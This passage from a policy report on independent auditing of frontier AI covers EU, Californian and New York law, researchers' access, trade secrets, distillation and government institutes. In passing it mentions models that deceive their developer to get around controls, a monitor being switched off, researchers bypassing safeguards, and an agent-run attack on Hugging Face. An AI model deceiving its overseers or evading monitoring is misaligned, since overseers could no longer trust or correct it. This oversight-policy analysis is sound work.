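A contract that says only that the two sides will discuss disagreements lets the company decide the outcome, because it already has the data. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, either through OpenAI's executives or directly, so it can appeal to someone other than the people who refused it. The committee is independent of management, but it belongs to an organisation with a large interest in what the report concludes.

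The committee could also take too long to answer. If Transluce asks for more transcripts in the second week and the committee answers three weeks later, the pilot has one week left. A deadline of, say, three working days would help, with the visit extended whenever the company misses it.

The parties could appoint an outside referee, who has signed the same confidentiality agreement, to settle disputes about redactions. The referee would read the disputed passage, hear why the company considers it secret, and decide whether the public needs it. This suits know-how particularly well, since the argument is usually about a few passages. The company would have to show them to only one person besides the several auditors who have already seen them.

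### Testing without a contract

Researchers with ordinary accounts accept the same terms of service as everyone else, without negotiation, and those terms can forbid their research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* reports that leading companies' terms prohibit outside research on safety and trustworthiness, in effect threatening researchers with bans or legal action. For example, the companies' policies don't allow anyone to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess a threat to national security.

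Restrictions on distillation add to the problem because companies usually forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, and many experiments require training a model. For example, an outsider can't check Anthropic's claim that distilled copies can help with dangerous work without distilling a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues distilled GPT-5.4 mini, and their results are relevant to the companies' own defences. A student model with eight billion weights doesn't compete commercially with a frontier model, but a researcher may not want to risk losing an account if the company disagrees.

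A 2026 open letter, which the software developer Willison quotes, asks policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation, and mentions evaluation as one of distillation's uses. Anthropic did not sign it. The companies could resolve most of these cases by exempting models that researchers train for a study and don't release or sell. They would lose very little, since the exemption would not cover a distiller who meant to use the copy.

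Automatic enforcement can catch researchers who have broken no rule. Anthropic discovered the campaigns it reported in February partly because it kept receiving huge numbers of variations on one prompt. A researcher who tests for bias also sends thousands of variations on one prompt, changing only a name or a political party. A search for rare faults can also take 30,000 prompts.

Blocked requests also distort results. Suppose a model misbehaves on 30 of those 30,000 prompts, but a filter against distillation blocks 20 of the 30 because they ask for detailed reasoning. The researcher would see 10 failures in 29,980 replies and conclude that the model misbehaves about a third as often as it does. The company could avoid this by labelling blocked requests, so that researchers can distinguish them from the model's own refusals.

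Companies can tell the distillers from researchers fairly well if they look beyond volume and repetition. The distillers used hundreds or thousands of coordinated accounts under false names, whereas a researcher usually has one account and will say who owns it. However, some legitimate checks require hiding from the company, such as when an auditor buys replies anonymously to find out whether customers get the audited model. A contract could allow a fixed number of secret accounts and have a third party hold the list, so that the company could confirm afterwards whose they were.

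### Safe harbours and vetted researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do good-faith research within agreed rules. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one to cover outside evaluation of AI, according to Stanford HAI. A company would need to promise neither to sue researchers who follow the rules nor to close their accounts. Losing an account may deter researchers more than the risk of a lawsuit if their other work depends on that account, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains.

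When the Knight essay appeared, OpenAI, Google and Meta already offered some legal protection for research on security flaws, but not for research on safety and trustworthiness. That division makes little sense for hidden reasoning, because a single project can include work that falls outside security research. Javaheri and colleagues reported a flaw that exposes full traces, which looks like security research, but they also trained student models on those traces, which does not. A safe harbour limited to security might cover only the first part of their project.

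The essay also objects that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A promise with that condition does little to reassure a researcher about to publish a result that embarrasses the company. A company could instead define good faith in advance, for example as reporting serious flaws before publication, taking no more data than the study needs, and not releasing a model trained on that data. A university or an independent panel could then rule on disputes.

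Distillers already pose as researchers, so companies will reasonably worry that they would claim the same protection. But a safe harbour doesn't require a company to hand over anything it hides from other customers. The company could keep its filters and query limits, suspend an account while it checks the owner's identity, and still promise to restore the account of a genuine researcher.

Vetted researcher programmes give approved people extra access, so they must control quantity more carefully. A hundred researchers with 300 raw traces each would have 30,000 between them, enough to help a distiller. It would be safer for most of them to read raw traces on the company's systems and export only notes and measurements. Final answers need less protection. If each of the hundred sent 30,000 prompts, they would receive three million answers in total, about as many exchanges as Alibaba's campaign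 made on its busiest day.

Vetting favours people at well-known institutions, who can easily prove their identity, and excludes some capable independents. It also gives the company another way to choose its critics. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, only a relatively small group of researchers selected by the companies had legal authorisation to evaluate models already on sale. A company could instead let universities and research institutes vouch for applicants, and itself check only for fraud and security risks. It would then have no reason to ask what applicants hoped to find, and the sponsoring institution could object if the company dropped a researcher after they published a critical paper.

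## What the law requires of companies and auditors

An AI company can refuse to sign a contract with an auditor. Among the main laws on advanced AI in the European Union and the United States, only the EU's AI Act gives a regulator access to the models themselves, whether or not the company agrees. American laws mostly require companies to publish documents about their safety work.

### The EU's power to inspect a model

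The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its enforcement powers began in 2026 for new models and will cover older ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model to check whether a company is obeying the Act, if the information already gathered doesn't settle the question. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic" risks, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission has to state its reasons and set a deadline. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft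 reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that more detailed rules came into force on 10 August 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can request the weights, access to the computers that run the model, and permission to inspect and change the model's state during use. It can request all the access the company's own employees have, and in principle more.

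The regulation doesn't mention reasoning traces, but a company whose own staff can read them would struggle to argue that the Commission can't. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Private auditors have mostly had to rely on contracts to keep the company from seeing their tests.

A company can't refuse a request just because the material is a trade secret. The relevant rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, obliges everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. A company can therefore argue that the Commission doesn't need the weights because reading the traces would answer its question.

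The duty of confidence has exceptions. Margoni and King (2026) point out that Article 78 is subject to the limits in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive on lawful disclosure and the public interest. For example, the Directive protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing, if they act to protect the general public interest.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It must consider their independence, including any contracts with the company or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI, so if the Commission judges independence strictly, it might reject the organisations that know these models best. The regulation doesn't disqualify them automatically, and reading it that way would be unwise while so few people have examined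 a leading model from the inside.

The Act's biggest gap is that it doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The AI Office probably could not have demanded access to the internal research model that ran most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the EU handles claims of secrecy

If the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, it can make a company justify its claims of secrecy document by document. The company may also have to supply a redacted version and describe each redacted item without revealing the secret. If the company doesn't do this, the Commission can treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can disclose even a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must give the company at least a week's notice.

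These terms are much tougher than METR's at Anthropic, where the company made the final decision on every redaction, but they apply only to penalty proceedings. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish the results of an ordinary evaluation, so the public could learn less from one than it learned from METR's heavily redacted report.

The regulation also shows that limited disclosure to a rival's advisers can work. A company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence, which may include another company's secrets. The accused company's own staff get redacted copies, but a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full documents if they agree not to pass them on. If one of them takes a job with the accused company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they have to tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access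 to the documents. AI companies have asked for stricter limits than these on auditors, even though auditors don't work for a rival.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, written by 13 independent experts, to help companies comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. The chapter for the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators as well as run their own tests. The table compares the outside evaluations with the AI Office's own.

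| | Evaluation by the AI Office | Outside evaluation under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The Commission | The company |
| Access to the model | Can include weights, source code and everything employees can reach | "As appropriate", activations, gradients, raw output scores, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Time | The Commission sets a deadline for access | At least 20 working days for most evaluations |
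| What the company learns about the tests | The Commission can have logging switched off | The company can't store or analyse test inputs or outputs without permission |
| Secrecy | EU law on professional secrecy | The evaluator agrees to protect commercial secrets |
| If the company refuses | A fine | No fine under the Code itself, but the company may find it harder to show that it complies with the Act |

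The Code lists chains of thought among what evaluators may need, so a signatory can't claim that raw reasoning is always off limits. But the phrase "as appropriate" is open to dispute, and the company can take the security risks of deeper access into account. Under a separate measure, signatories promise some independent evaluators free access after release, including to reasoning traces, and promise not to retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish their findings. This is close to the safe harbour that researchers have been requesting since 2024, but it covers only evaluators whom the company accepts.

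Two exemptions weaken the duty to use outside evaluators. The first covers models that are no riskier than one already judged safe. It mostly applies to minor models, because the new model can't score noticeably higher than the old one on any relevant benchmark. The second applies if a company looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and can't find one. Companies could often fail to find one, since the AI Evaluator Forum has only about a dozen organisations and several large companies compete for their time. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model.

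### California, New York and Congress

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, imposes its main duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they approach using outside assessors. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company that involved none could comply by saying so.

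Under SB 53, giving an unreleased model to an evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so early access for auditors doesn't trigger the law's publication duties. SB 53 also covers internal use, which the EU's law mostly doesn't. Large developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, and SB 53 doesn't give the Office a right to test the models.

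Companies may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These grounds are narrower than OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to cut "non-public information", since a fact can be non-public without being a trade secret. The rules apply only to SB 53 documents, so they didn't cover Anthropic's cuts to METR's report in November, which were a private matter between the two organisations.

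SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a serious danger, provided they report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside auditors. It would therefore not protect an engineer who told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor, though it might if the engineer told the attorney general instead.

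The law's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger it. A reportable incident must generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The clause that comes closest covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

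New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure by the company, and neither gives independent auditors a general right to examine models.

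The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, gives auditors no rights unless Congress passes it. Goyal and colleagues mention that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. That would be a large step, but requiring an audit doesn't determine what the auditor can see. If a federal law left access and redactions to negotiation, companies could satisfy it with contracts much like the ones they already sign.

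### Whether showing a secret forfeits it

A company that shows a trade secret to an auditor generally keeps its legal protection, provided that the auditor has agreed to keep the secret.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive define a trade secret in similar ways. The information must be secret and valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. A company can still meet the last requirement if it shares the information with people who have a duty of confidence, such as its own engineers. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and firms that test their security.

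Trade secret protection ends when the owner discloses the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The US Supreme Court said so in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned research data that Monsanto had given the government to get its pesticides approved. Congress later changed the law to let the government disclose such data. The court held that disclosing data Monsanto had submitted while the law promised confidentiality could amount to taking its property, and so require compensation. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after the law changed, because it knew the new terms.

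The same reasoning suggests that a legislature could make some audit evidence public if it announced the rule before companies handed the evidence over. A law that made public what companies had already given in confidence would be easier to challenge.

Trade-secret law gives companies a reason to treat customers and auditors differently. A company could hardly claim that its raw traces were secret if it sent them to millions of customers who had no duty of confidence. But it can show them to ten auditors under a non-disclosure agreement without weakening its claim. If the auditors then publish thirty snippets with the company's permission, only those snippets lose their secrecy.

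The legal right is less useful if somebody leaks the secret. The company can sue the auditor, and perhaps a rival that knew where the information came from, but it can't make a training method secret again. It should therefore worry mainly about whether it can trust the auditor, and the law on forfeiture is a poor reason to refuse access.

A non-disclosure agreement also doesn't protect a company from every report of wrongdoing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, without liability under trade-secret law, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who found evidence of one could give it to California's attorney general, although the company might still try to sue for breach of contract.

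### Federal measures against distillation

The US federal measures taken or considered against distillation mainly target China. CNAS describes two from April 2026 and proposes several more.

| Measure | Status | Target | Provision for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 | The White House issued it on 23 April 2026 | Foreign entities, mainly in China | CNAS mentions none |
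| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | A House committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026 | "Entities of concern" | CNAS mentions none |
| Sanctions order | CNAS proposal | Foreign distillers and the services that help them | A narrow definition meant to spare legitimate research |
| Guidance on sharing warning signs between companies | CNAS proposal | Suspicious accounts and requests | Companies should not share legitimate users' personal details |

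The memorandum sets out help for American companies and consequences for foreign distillers. The bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter those distillers. An American or British auditor is unlikely to be an "entity of concern", so the lack of an express exception for auditors may do little harm. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation would also leave out most Western researchers, because it covers only large-scale copying for a foreign adversary or entities it controls.

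The definition is stricter for researchers in China. It covers people who develop models for any organisation under Chinese jurisdiction, and access counts as unauthorised if it breaks a company's terms or geographical limits. A university laboratory in Beijing could fall within it for distilling Claude on a large scale, even if the purpose was to study whether safeguards survive distillation. An exception for research could solve this if the government had a way to check who qualified.

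Sharing warning signs could cause auditors more trouble at other companies. CNAS wants companies to exchange hashes of suspicious prompts, which would show when several companies had received the same prompt without revealing its text. It says matching hashes would indicate a distillation campaign. But safety researchers also send identical prompts to several companies' models to compare them. If the companies acted on matches automatically, a researcher running a standard safety test could lose access to all of those models at once. The system would need a list of known tests and a person to whom researchers could appeal.

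Existing criminal law may be a greater risk for some researchers than the new measures. CNAS, writing about distillers, says that using fraudulent credentials to get into American platforms may be wire fraud or a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An auditor who opened secret accounts under false names without the company's written permission might run the same risk.

### Government institutes as auditors

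Government institutes seem well suited to have deep access to AI models. They don't compete with AI companies or depend on them for fees, and they can use classified information. American law also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, which is a stronger deterrent than most non-disclosure agreements. But an institute can lose its independence to politicians as well as to companies, and the American institute is having trouble staying independent.

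The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 8 November, cites two anonymous former officials as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and the director before that lasted only days. In August members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

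In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Kratsios, whose office also issued the April memorandum against distillation, would then help protect AI companies from copying and oversee some of the people who test their models. One person can do both jobs, but they could conflict when an auditor wants to publish something that a company says would help China.

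Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, its whole budget would pay for at most ten moderate (AAL-2) audits a year. But more money and influence would not help the public judge the companies if the centre kept its results to itself.

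Britain's AISI is in a better position. Its budget is about $80 million by the Associated Press's comparison, and it still publishes results, including some that companies would probably prefer not to see, such as its December findings on monitoring. But AISI has relied on voluntary agreements with companies, so, like METR, it has had to worry about whether they will invite it back. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but no comparable public record of testing frontier models.

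An institute could be especially useful for giving a second opinion on evidence that is withheld from the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies publish redacted reports and give the full versions to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. If AISI or CAISSI had received the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report, its experts could have said publicly whether they agreed with METR's interpretation, without revealing the figures. They would need a legal right to publish that opinion without approval from the company or ministers. CAISSI would be a poor choice for this role until it resumes publishing and its staff have clear protection from political interference.
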